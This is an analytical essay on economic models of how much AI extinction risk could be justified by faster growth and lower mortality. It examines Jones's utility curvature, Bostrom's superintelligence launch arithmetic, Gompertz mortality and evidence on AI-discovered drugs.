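Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, also found that the elasticity is higher where incomes are lower. Jones's formula gives the same pattern, because 1 ÷ v(c) is larger for poorer people when γ is 1 or more. But the formula cannot give an elasticity below γ, so an elasticity of 0.55 in rich countries is incompatible with a γ of 2 and even with logarithmic utility (γ = 1).

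Taken literally, these estimates would overturn the cautious result. An elasticity of exactly 1 implies a γ of about 0.83, which removes the ceiling on utility and raises the cutoff for growth alone from 4.9% to 80%. An elasticity of 0.55 implies a γ of about 0.4. Permanent growth of 10% is infinitely valuable at that γ, so the planner would accept any risk short of certainty.

However, these studies mostly compare people or countries with different incomes, but the planner needs to know how the value of life changes as a whole society grows richer. Fewer studies follow the VSL over time, and they give higher figures. Hall and Jones cite two, by Costa and Kahn and by Hammitt, Liu and Liu, in which the value of life rose roughly twice as fast as income. That would support a γ of about 2.

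More recent data weaken this support. Costa and Kahn's US figures cover 1940 to 1980. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones 2026) extends them with the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $13.7 million. After inflation, the combined series grows by more than 4% a year up to 1980 but by only 0.4% a year from 1980 to 2024. Over the whole period, VSL grows by 2.2% a year and consumption by about 2%, implying an elasticity near 1.1 and a γ slightly below 1. The two parts of the series come from different methods, so the apparent slowdown may be partly measurement error. Even so, the case for an elasticity of 2 depends heavily on the data from 1940 to 1980.

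### Evidence from saving and work

Economists also infer γ from choices unrelated to death. Someone with a high γ gains little from an extra dollar in a year when they are already well off, so they prefer steady consumption and postpone little of it when interest rates rise. In the standard model, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move consumption between years, equals 1 ÷ γ.

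Jones cites several careful household studies that put this elasticity well below 1, which means a γ well above 1. Two others, one by Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio and one by Gruber, found an elasticity above 1, which would put γ below 1. Research on share prices and on hours of work generally supports a γ above 1, often above 1.5. Hall and Jones chose a γ of 2 based on all three kinds of research.

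This evidence supports Jones's preferred range more than the VSL studies do. But the people in these studies were deciding when to spend or how much to work, not choosing between money and survival. The inference is sound only if the same parameter value applies to both kinds of choice.

### Attitudes to risk and attitudes to timing

In the standard model, γ measures both how much people dislike gambling with their consumption and how much they dislike consumption that varies from year to year. These two attitudes need not go together, since a person might insist on a steady income and still be fairly willing to take risks.

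Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, separate risk aversion from the elasticity of intertemporal substitution by using Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which have a parameter for each. In an earlier version, they proposed that both are below 1. The standard model rules this out because each is the reciprocal of the other in that model.

Cordoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond expected utility in the economics of health and longevity*, object that the standard model can imply that poor people value their lives at less than the income they would lose by dying, or even at less than nothing. They trace the problem to the assumption that people do not care whether they learn early or late how long they will live. Separate parameters allow people to strongly prefer steady consumption while the value they put on life stays in proportion to their income. The studies of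 saving then no longer imply that utility has a ceiling.

This would greatly change the planner's decision. Suppose the parameter for timing is 2 and the discount rate is 2%, as in Jones's main case. Growth of 10% a year is then as good as a constant income of six times today's, and growth of 2% is as good as twice today's, so the AI in effect triples consumption. Suppose also that risk aversion is about 0.83, which means a person would give up 6% of their consumption to avoid a 1% risk of death, roughly as in Jones's calibration. The cutoff for growth alone rises from 4.9% to 17%, and infinite consumption would again justify any risk short of certainty. The exact cutoff depends on these values, but people who save as if γ were 2 could reasonably accept much more danger than Jones's planner does.

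### New goods and the ceiling on utility

The calculations so far assume that the relation between consumption and utility stays the same as people grow richer, but it may change if growth brings new kinds of goods. In a talk on *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is the horse. Its economists would probably conclude that extra consumption soon becomes almost worthless. They would be right about horses, but could not have anticipated the goods people would later invent.

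Trammell and Jones make the argument precise by putting a separate ceiling on the happiness each good can bring. Unlimited apples on a given day cannot bring unlimited happiness, but every invention raises the total possible happiness by adding a new good. Their example is the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods that existed then would have done little for him. This argument is a serious challenge to Jones's own earlier result, although the example also shows how hard it is to separate the two benefits of AI, since the product Rothschild lacked was a medicine.

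To measure progress without assuming a fixed curve, Trammell and Jones return to the VSL, which equals the utility a person expects from the rest of their life divided by the utility of one more dollar. Interest rates indicate how quickly the utility of one more dollar falls, because people save until a dollar spent now and a dollar saved for later are worth the same to them. The growth rate of lifetime utility is therefore the growth rate of the VSL plus the rate of time preference minus the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, using figures not adjusted for inflation, that is 6.0 + 1 − 4.7, or 2.3% a year.

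At that rate lifetime utility has risen about sevenfold since 1940, and another of their estimates gives a fivefold rise. The conventional method, which applies a fixed curve to the growth of consumption, shows only about a doubling. Under the formula for the risk cutoff, an AI that made the future five times as good as it would otherwise be would justify an extinction risk of up to 80%. But ordinary research also invents new goods, so the planner could count only the inventions that would have come later or not at all without the AI.

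The estimate is very sensitive to the choice of interest rate. Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940 if the correct rate were four percentage points above the yield on Treasury bills. Oddly, even their preferred figures show lifetime utility falling by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, although Americans gained the internet and several years of life expectancy in that period. The objection to a permanent ceiling seems sound, but we cannot yet tell from these data how fast the ceiling rises.

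### Why poorer people would accept more risk

A gamble on growth is more attractive to poorer people. If γ is 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year has a v(c) of 2.5 instead of 6, because each extra dollar still helps them a lot and they are further from the ceiling. With the rest of Jones's second model unchanged, their cutoff for growth alone is 10%, compared with 2.4% for someone who consumes $80,000. Jones expects people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, to be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for a much higher living standard.

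People with the same income may also differ in γ. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant of risk. If they are, the founders of AI companies might sincerely think a gamble is worth taking when most of the public would refuse it.

However, the difference between rich and poor depends on the disputed income elasticity of the VSL. If the VSL rises more than in proportion to income, a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to a poor person than to a rich one, so the poor will accept more risk for the same rate of growth. If it rises exactly in proportion, v(c) is 6 for everyone and they will all accept the same risk. The difference is already small with logarithmic utility, where the cutoff is 39% at $20,000 and 34% at $80,000.

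The model also gives everyone the same growth rate. If the gains from AI went mainly to the owners of AI companies, the poor would face the same extinction risk as everyone else but get much less growth, and their cutoff could be lower than that of the rich.

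## What halving mortality does to the acceptable risk of extinction

An AI that speeds up research in general would probably speed up medical research too. Jones suggests that an AI able to raise growth to 10% a year might also produce cures for cancer and heart disease, so he repeats his calculation with a mortality rate of 0.5% a year instead of 1%. In his main case, the acceptable risk of extinction rises about sixfold, and most of the increase does not depend on how quickly extra income loses its value.

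The death rate matters to the planner because it determines how many people are alive to enjoy each later year. At a death rate of 1% a year, 61 of every 100 people alive today would be alive in 50 years, and 37 in a century. At 0.5%, the numbers are 78 and 61.

To include this, the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each moment and discounts the total:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

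Halving the death rate, m, lowers the effective discount rate, R = ρ − b + m, from 2% to 1.5% a year.

### The calculation with γ at 2

With γ at 2, the welfare formula used for growth alone becomes:

U = 7 ÷ R − 1 ÷ (R + g)

Putting in the growth rates and discount rates gives four possible futures:

| Future | Effective discount rate (R) | Growth (g) | Welfare (U) | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
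| No AI | 2% | 2% | 325.0 | – |
| Faster growth only | 2% | 10% | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Halved mortality only | 1.5% | 2% | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Both | 1.5% | 10% | 458.0 | 29.0% |

With both faster growth and halved mortality, the cutoff is 1 − 325.0 ÷ 458.0, or 29.0%. Jones reports this cutoff and the one for faster growth alone. The cutoff for halved mortality alone comes from the same equations.

Faster growth and lower mortality together add 133 points of welfare. Growth alone would add 17, and lower mortality alone would add 113. If AI left growth at 2% and cut the death rate only from 1% to 0.9%, the planner would accept a 5.2% risk of extinction, slightly more than for permanent growth of 10%.

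Repeating the calculation for other values of γ shows how differently the two benefits behave:

| Curvature (γ) | Faster growth only | Halved mortality only | Both | Halved mortality and infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Unlike the cutoff for growth, the cutoff for halved mortality barely depends on γ and stays between 25% and 29%. So although economists disagree about γ, they should still roughly agree on the value of halving mortality.

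The extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for both faster growth and halved mortality depends on γ. With near-logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 57% risk. With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption barely changes the acceptable risk once mortality has halved.

### Years of life on both sides of the gamble

Jones explains the result by pointing out that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". The benefit of better medicine and the risk of extinction are both measured in years of life, whereas the benefit of growth is measured in dollars.

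The simplest way to see this is to hold consumption at today's level forever. Total welfare is then the utility of one year divided by the effective discount rate. Without AI it is 6 ÷ 0.02, or 300, and with halved mortality it is 6 ÷ 0.015, or 400. The cutoff is 1 − 300 ÷ 400, or 25%. If a year of life had a utility of 60 instead of 6, both totals would be ten times as large and the cutoff would still be 25%. The utility of a year cancels, leaving only the ratio of the two discount rates:

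δ* ≈ 1 − (ρ − b + m with AI) ÷ (ρ − b + m without AI)

When consumption grows, the exact cutoff is slightly higher because people who live longer enjoy more of the later, richer years. This is why it is 25.8% rather than 25% when γ is 2.

If economists undervalue life, as some people think, a planner using this rule should accept less extinction risk for growth alone. Raising the value of a life-year can bring that cutoff as close to zero as one likes. But it cannot push the cutoff for growth and halved mortality together below 25%, because it magnifies the loss from extinction and the gain from medicine equally.

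Jones makes the same point with his simpler model, in which the AI adds a small extinction risk every year. A person's chance of surviving T years is then e^(−(δ+m)T), where δ is the yearly extinction risk and m is the ordinary death rate, so only their sum matters. Suppose an AI adds an extinction risk of 0.5% a year and cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each person still has a 1% chance of dying in any year, so for the planner the lower death rate fully offsets the extinction risk, even before counting any growth. This assumes that extinction is no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, which many people would dispute.

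### How much the discount rate matters

The gamble's losses and gains are measured in the same units but come at different times. Extinction takes away every future year, starting with the next one. Lower mortality helps slowly, because at a hazard of 1% most people would have survived the next few decades anyway. If consumption is constant and the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, nearly half of the benefit comes more than a century after adoption, even after discounting.

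A planner who discounts the future more heavily therefore accepts less risk for the sake of longer life. With γ at 2, Jones's equations give these cutoffs for different values of ρ − b, including his own 1%:

| ρ − b | Mortality only, by the simple rule | Mortality only | Growth only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 51.0% | 3.5% | 52.1% |
| 1% | 25% | 25.8% | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3% | 12.5% | 12.9% | 5.7% | 17.8% |

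A lower discount rate makes faster growth less valuable, as it does infinite consumption, but it makes lower mortality more valuable because it gives more weight to the later years, when the benefits come. Jones tries an even lower rate, at which the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk exceeds 90%, but such a result depends heavily on whether people not yet born count.

The discount rate also limits how much extinction risk any medical advance could justify. Even if AI abolished death from every other cause, the simple rule with ρ − b at 1% would have the planner accept a risk of at most 1 − 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

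Jones assumes that ρ is 1% and does not derive it from data. Market interest rates would be a poor substitute because they include two things the model already counts elsewhere. People demand interest partly because they expect to be richer later, which the curvature of utility captures, and partly because they might die before the money arrives, which the mortality hazard captures. This suggests that ρ should be lower than the rates people face when they save or borrow. But even if ρ were 3%, the planner would accept more than twice as much risk for halved mortality as for fast growth.

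### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom asks the narrower question of whether people already alive could expect to live longer if developers launched superintelligence immediately than if they never launched it. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of those people count.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, which is roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that if the launch succeeds, rejuvenation treatments would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (roughly 1 divided by 0.0007).

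Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. People can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years with superintelligence and 40 without it. The launch raises life expectancy as long as x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97.1%. Bostrom also considers much weaker medicine that adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing is hard to treat. People who survive the launch then have 60 years left instead of 40, and the cutoff falls to 33.3%.

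Better years would raise the cutoffs further. If q stands for the quality of a year of life, Bostrom's general condition is:

x < 1 − (q without AI × m with AI) ÷ (q with AI × m without AI)

If life after the launch were twice as good, Bostrom's cutoffs would be 98.6% for the 1,400-year life and 66.7% for the 60-year one. If it were ten times as good, they would be 99.7% and 93.3%. Quality of life has little effect on the cutoff when the medicine adds many centuries, but a large effect when it adds only decades.

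Under Jones's utility function with γ at 2, higher income alone could not double the quality of a year, because the best possible year is only one-sixth better than today's. An improvement of that size would raise the 33% cutoff to 43% instead of 67%. But Bostrom also imagines better health, with doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and returning worn joints and clogged arteries to a youthful state. Someone who has lost their memory or mobility might well consider the restored life more than twice as good.

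If quality of life stays the same, Bostrom's condition is the simple rule from Jones's model with time preference (ρ) and births (b) both set to zero. The gap between Jones's cutoff of 29% and Bostrom's 97% therefore comes mostly from different inputs. If AI cut mortality to Bostrom's 0.07% a year in Jones's model, with everything else unchanged, the cutoff would rise to about 50%. Setting ρ − b to zero as well would raise it to about 93%. Most of the remaining gap comes from Bostrom's higher starting mortality, 2.5% a year for people with 40 years left.

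### The comparison with risky surgery

Bostrom objects to some critics' comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence will still die. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation carries a much larger risk of death on a single day, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect many years in better health.

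He also reverses the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban. He writes that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and ignoring those deaths makes the world without superintelligence look safer than it is.

This is a fair correction to arguments that count only the danger from AI. But the comparison is appealing partly because the patient has almost nothing left to lose, whereas Bostrom's average person has 40 years left. By his arithmetic, giving up 40 years for a 3% chance of 1,400 is exactly as good as giving up six months for a 3% chance of 17.5 years. Many people would find the second gamble easier to accept, and time preference is one possible reason. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the patient with six months left should accept a risk of up to 96%,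 and the person with 40 years left only about 44%.

The acceptable risk also differs from person to person. Bostrom acknowledges that old and sick people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people. With a 3% time preference, his formula gives a cutoff of 76% for someone with ten years left and 34% for someone with sixty. If the risk were 50%, a launch would be a good gamble only for the first person, but both would have to take it.

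A surgical patient can refuse an operation, but a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, complained that the analysis leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner and leaves out the patient's own preferences. The commenter added that people want things a count of life-years omits, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that, whoever ought to decide about AI, a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the odds. He also said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might form part of a more plausible view.

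That reply limits what the 97% figure can support. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The go/no-go model cannot justify acceleration by itself, because it compares launching now with never launching and leaves out the option of waiting for the risk to fall, so someone could accept all its numbers and still consistently favor a delay.

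### What a 3% time preference does to 1,400 years

Bostrom next allows for time preference by replacing each mortality hazard m in the formula with m + ρ. The time preference rate ρ is separate from the chance of dying before a future year arrives, which m already covers.

With ρ at 3%, a remaining life of 40 years is worth 1 ÷ 0.055, or about 18 years in present terms. A remaining life of 1,400 years is worth 1 ÷ 0.0307, or about 33 years. The longer life lasts thirty-five times as long but is less than twice as valuable, so the cutoff drops from 97% to 44%. Living forever would raise it only to 45%, because nearly all the value of an extremely long life lies in its first century or so.

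The cutoff for the 60-year life falls from 33% to 15%. For the 1,400-year life, the cutoff is 61% with time preference of 1.5% a year and 32% with 5%. Bostrom's tables are consistent with these figures. When the risk cannot fall and time preference is 3%, he finds that an immediate launch is worthwhile at a risk of 20% but never at 50%.

He emphasizes the higher cutoffs more than the lower ones, and he can recover much of the difference by assuming that life after the launch is better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, the cutoff with a 3% time preference is 72%. Discounting reduces the value of a better life less than the value of extra centuries, because the improvement can begin immediately. Once people discount the future, the case for accepting a risk well above one-half depends more on how good life would become than on how long it would last.

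People may be wrong to discount their own later years at 3%. Someone who reaches 300 will presumably value that year as much as they value this one now. Ignoring that means treating one's later self rather like a stranger, and many philosophers consider such impatience a mistake. But the model is meant to reflect the interests of people now alive, which is hard to do while overriding how they actually weigh the near future against the distant one.

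### Whether extra years keep their value

Jones's planner and Bostrom's simplest model both assume that the thousandth year of a life is as good as the fortieth, apart from any discounting. Health economists often make the same assumption when they measure the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in poorer health as less. According to *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y*, the general model multiplies the utility of a person's state of health by the utility of the length of time they spend in it. In practice, researchers usually replace the utility of the length of time with the number of years.

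Bostrom uses a hypothetical coin toss to test the assumption that people value every year of life equally. If the coin lands heads, your remaining life doubles, and if it lands tails, you die immediately. Under that assumption, you would be indifferent to the bet, and the smallest extra reward should persuade you to take it. Bostrom thinks that few people would accept, and that many might still refuse if heads also brought $10,000 or one more year of life.

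Halving a constant hazard doubles life expectancy, so accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for halved mortality is very close to the coin toss. Without discounting, Jones's simple rule puts the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk at exactly 50%. If people would refuse to toss the coin for their own lives, a planner who tossed it for them would need some other justification.

However, even a slight decline in the value of extra years makes a fair coin flip a bad bet, so a refusal does not show how large the decline is. It would be more informative to ask how small the risk of death must be before people accept the doubling. Someone who refuses at 50% but accepts at 40% values later years much more than someone who still refuses at 10%.

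Bostrom quantifies this decline with the same family of functions that Jones uses for consumption. The utility of a life containing x discounted QALYs is proportional to x^(1−γ), where γ now measures how fast the value of extra years falls as life gets longer. He sets γ at 0.26, so utility is proportional to x^0.74. Doubling x then multiplies utility by 1.67 instead of 2, and a person would accept a risk of up to 40% in exchange for the doubling. For someone who would accept a risk of at most 10%, γ would have to be about 0.85.

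The figure of 0.26 comes from experiments in health economics. Bostrom cites Bleichrodt and Pinto, who estimated utility curves for length of life in different states of health, and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, who found that a power function predicted people's choices best overall. Estimates of the exponent typically lie between 0.65 and 0.85, which corresponds to a curvature between 0.15 and 0.35.

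*QALYs without bias?* shows one way to measure the curve. The researchers scaled each person's answers so that the longest gain in life that person considered had a length of one and a utility of one. If every year were worth the same, utility plotted against length would be a straight line with an area of one-half beneath it. An area above one-half means the early years of the gain are worth more than the later ones. The researchers also fitted a power function to the same answers, where an exponent below 1 means the same thing.

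The curvature and the discount rate have very different effects on Bostrom's cutoffs:

| Remaining life with AI (40 years without) | Every year counts equally | Curvature of 0.26 | Time preference of 3% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% | 44% | 35% |
| 60 years | 33% | 26% | 15% | 11% |

With no discounting, a curvature of 0.35 would still leave the first cutoff at 90%. Jones's simple rule is somewhat more sensitive to curvature. If nobody new is born and time preference is 1%, applying a curvature of 0.26 to each person's expected discounted years lowers the rule's cutoff for halved mortality from 25% to 19%.

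The difference between the middle two columns of the table is troubling because the two adjustments have almost the same effect over an ordinary lifetime. For someone certain to live 40 more years, the first 20 account for 60% of the total value with a curvature of 0.26 and 65% with a 3% time preference. But a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life with the curvature, and less than twice as much with the time preference. Experiments that ask about a few decades therefore cannot show whether the right cutoff is nearer 93% or 44%.

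Using both adjustments may also count the same preference twice. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, which studied what people would pay for a QALY, notes that if people discount the future, the value they place on length of life will follow this kind of curve. Part of the measured 0.26 could therefore reflect time preference, in which case the 35% in the last column would be too low. The cutoff with time preference alone is 44%, so this possible error is much smaller than the uncertainty about the discount rate.

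People might also refuse the coin toss because they dislike losing years more than they like gaining them. *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss* models people as judging a length of life against a reference point, such as the number of years they expect to live, and weighing gains and losses differently. Suppose someone feels the loss of 40 expected years twice as strongly as a gain of 40. They would risk those years to double them only if the chance of death were below one-third, even if each added year were as good as the last.

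This explanation could justify a different policy. If later years are worth less to people, the planner should count them for less. But if people refuse only because they weigh the loss more heavily than the gain, the planner has to decide whether that is a considered preference or a bias. Thinking of the years from 40 to 80 as a bonus beforehand does not make them half as good to live through.

The value of extra years might also have a ceiling, as the utility of consumption does in Jones's model. Bostrom tries an exponential function that has one, though he notes that power functions usually fit the experiments better. With his calibration, no life, however long, could be worth more than 250 years that each counted as much as the very first. Without discounting, the cutoff for the 1,400-year life would be about 85%. A lower ceiling would lower the cutoff much more. If 40 more years already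 gave people half the good that any length of life could give, no medicine could justify a risk above 50% by lengthening life alone.

On the extreme version, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it brings little benefit. A healthy 30-year-old who can expect to reach 70 would gain almost nothing from longer life and could lose 40 good years. An old person would have little to gain and little to lose. The acceptable risk would then depend almost entirely on whether AI made life better.

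Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He suspects that people are thinking of the illness, loneliness and lost independence that now come with age, which rejuvenation is supposed to remove. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how unwilling they were. Patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

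These answers are good evidence against the idea that life loses its value at 70, since the patients were well past that age and in poor health. They are much weaker evidence about the value of a 1,400-year life. The patients were valuing a single year that might have been their last, and someone can value that year highly without thinking that their tenth century would be worth as much as their first.

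## Whether AI could halve mortality, and what halving would mean

In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy only because the risk of dying is the same at every age. With realistic death rates, the same halving adds about eight years.

### Why halved death rates add about eight years

If the hazard of death is constant, a 90-year-old is as likely as a 20-year-old to reach their next birthday. Anyone saved by medicine can then expect to live as many more years as a newborn.

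But as the actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed in 1825, adult death rates rise by a roughly constant proportion with each year of age. In modern populations they double about every eight years. If m(x) is the death rate at age x, then:

m(x + 8) ≈ 2 × m(x)

Halving all death rates would therefore give each adult the risk of dying of someone eight years younger. A 60-year-old would have the death rate that a 52-year-old has now, and would not reach today's rate for 60-year-olds until age 68. Life expectancy would rise by slightly less than eight years, because a few people would still die before the ages at which they would benefit most.

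An official life table gives a similar answer. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table* reprints American figures for 2021, which imply that a man of 60 had about a 1.4% chance of dying within a year and a man of 76 about 4.4%. The rate doubled roughly every ten years between those ages, and the remaining life expectancy at 77 implies that it then doubled about every seven. Halving all these rates would raise a 60-year-old man's remaining life expectancy from 20.4 years to about 26.5. He gains six years instead of eight because he has less life left in which to benefit. The pandemic raised death rates in 2021, but the gain depends mainly on how steeply the rates rise with age.

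American life expectancy at birth was 78.4 years in 2023 (Murphy, Kochanek and colleagues 2024, *Mortality in the United States, 2023*). Halving the death rate at every age would raise it to about 86. To double the 78.4 years through lower death rates alone, medicine would have to cut the rate at every age roughly 900-fold. Even a middle-aged person who can expect 40 more years would need a 97% cut to expect 80.

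Jones's planner cares about the death rate of the whole population, but that rate would not stay halved either. Deaths would halve at first, then rise again as the people medicine had saved grew old. With a constant number of births, the yearly death rate eventually settles at one divided by life expectancy. It would therefore fall from about 1.28% to 1.16%, or by less than a tenth.

### The acceptable risk for eight more years

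Bostrom's average person has 40 years left. If their risk of death did not change with age, halving it would give them 80 years, and they should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. If halving mortality gave them 48 years instead, the cutoff would be 1 − 40 ÷ 48, or about 17%. A 3% time preference would lower that 17% to about 8%, because the added years all come at the end of life.

These two figures assume that the length of life is known. Using a Gompertz curve to account for uncertainty about the date of death gives 47.6 years and cutoffs of 16% and 9%.

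Suppose the same person has a time preference of 1% and Jones's utility function with γ at 2, and AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. The faster growth alone would justify an extinction risk of about 6%. Faster growth and halved mortality together would justify a 40% risk if the hazard is constant, but about 20% if halving mortality adds eight years of life. Longer life is still the larger benefit in the eight-year case, but by a smaller margin.

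Jones also gives an example without a constant hazard, in which a fixed number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed time, and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%. If lifespans instead rise from 78.4 years to 86.4, the same formula gives only 9%. The 50% cutoff depends on lives doubling in length, so it does not show that halving death rates would justify such a risk.

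### Curing diseases, slowing ageing and reversing it

SIEPR's article moves straight from curing cancer and heart disease to doubling life expectancy, but curing both diseases would fall far short of doubling it. Each causes roughly a fifth of American deaths. If each causes that share at every age, curing either one would add between two and three years to the life of someone with 40 years left. Curing both would add about six.

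Slowing ageing would extend life much more, because the risk of death would rise more slowly with age. If death rates doubled every 16 years from now on instead of every eight, the same person could expect 65 more years. Bostrom's 1,400-year life requires going further and reversing ageing.

The table compares these advances for a person with 40 years left. It models their current mortality with a Gompertz curve and leaves out any rise in income or quality of life.

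| Medical advance | Years left with AI | Risk cutoff, no discounting | Risk cutoff, 3% time preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure for cancer | 42.4 | 6% | 3% |
| Cures for cancer and heart disease | 45.9 | 13% | 7% |
| All death rates halved | 47.6 | 16% | 9% |
| Ageing at half speed | 65 | 39% | 17% |
| Ageing fully reversed | 1,400 | 97% | 31% |

Replacing Bostrom's constant death rate with realistic ones leaves his undiscounted cutoff at 97% but lowers his discounted cutoff from 44% to 31%. Under a constant rate, many of the 40 years a person now expects come from a small chance of living to a very old age, and discounting makes those distant years almost worthless. In reality, a middle-aged person is very likely to survive the next 20 or 30 years, so they would lose more from extinction than Bostrom's discounted formula implies.

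Anyone who wants to justify a risk of one in four must therefore expect AI to slow ageing a great deal. A complete cure for cancer, the goal the Townhall column proposed for AI, would not come close to justifying that risk.

### How far life expectancy can rise

*In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) finds that American death rates would have to fall by 55% at all ages for life expectancy at birth to reach 85. Life expectancy was then about 75, so slightly more than halving mortality would add about ten years. The Gompertz rule gives about nine.

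In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), Olshansky, Willcox, Demetrius and colleagues studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, together with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. They found that life expectancy rose more slowly in that period than before it. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

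Halved death rates would bring a population close to that limit. If the death rate halves at every age, the probability of surviving to any given age becomes the square root of what it was, so a 2% chance of reaching 100 would become 14%.

Other researchers have long distrusted such ceilings. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) showed that female life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years. Experts had repeatedly announced limits that life expectancy soon passed. In 1928, for example, the insurance statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at about 65 years, which women in New Zealand had already exceeded.

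The biologist Steven Austad went further in 2000, when he bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150. Austad expects success to come from drugs that slow ageing, a possibility Olshansky and colleagues explicitly leave open. Their data are strong evidence that ordinary progress against one disease after another will not add many decades, but much weaker evidence about treatments that nobody used during the period they studied.

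### The case for rapid progress

Amodei made the optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), arguing that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He thought this could cure most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He pointed out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, that some drugs lengthen the lives of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years.

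The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because much of the twentieth-century gain came from saving infants and children, who had most of their lives ahead of them. Rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. The animal evidence is more relevant because it concerns ageing itself, though many treatments that work in rodents fail in people.

If ordinary progress continued at the officially projected rate, American death rates would take about 95 years to halve. The intermediate assumption in the Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2026) is that these rates, adjusted for age and sex, will fall by 0.73% a year over most of the 75-year projection. The agency's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) describes the intermediate assumptions as the trustees' best estimate as of February 2026.

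If AI delivered a century of that progress at once, it would therefore halve mortality, much as Jones supposes, but people would gain about eight years of life. Fifty years of progress would add only about four. For people to reach 150, AI would have to do something the actuaries do not expect ordinary medicine to do within a century.

### What AI has achieved in medicine so far

The evidence from clinical trials is encouraging but concerns gains much smaller than halving mortality. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase I, which mainly tests safety. That was well above the historical average. In phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the historical average. The number of drugs was small, but the results suggest that AI had become better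 at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones would help patients.

One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

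A much simpler use of AI has already reduced deaths in a randomized trial. In *AI-Enabled Electrocardiography Alert Intervention and All-Cause Mortality*, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors automatic warnings when a hospital patient's heart recording suggested a high risk of death. Among nearly 16,000 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when their doctors received the warnings, compared with 4.3% when they did not. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant, and the result applies only to hospital patients over three months. But the system only read heart recordings and had none of the abilities that make people fear extinction.

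National statistics would not yet show an effect of this size. Murphy and colleagues report that the age-adjusted American death rate fell by 6.0% between 2022 and 2023, about eight times the yearly decline that Social Security's actuaries expect in the long run. The country was recovering from the pandemic, and a change that large would hide any contribution from AI.

### What could slow the medicine down

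A drug usually takes around a decade to go from discovery to approval, and most candidates that enter human trials fail. Amodei argued in his 2024 essay that trials are slow largely because researchers must test drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year, and trials might also show quickly that a very effective treatment for ageing works.

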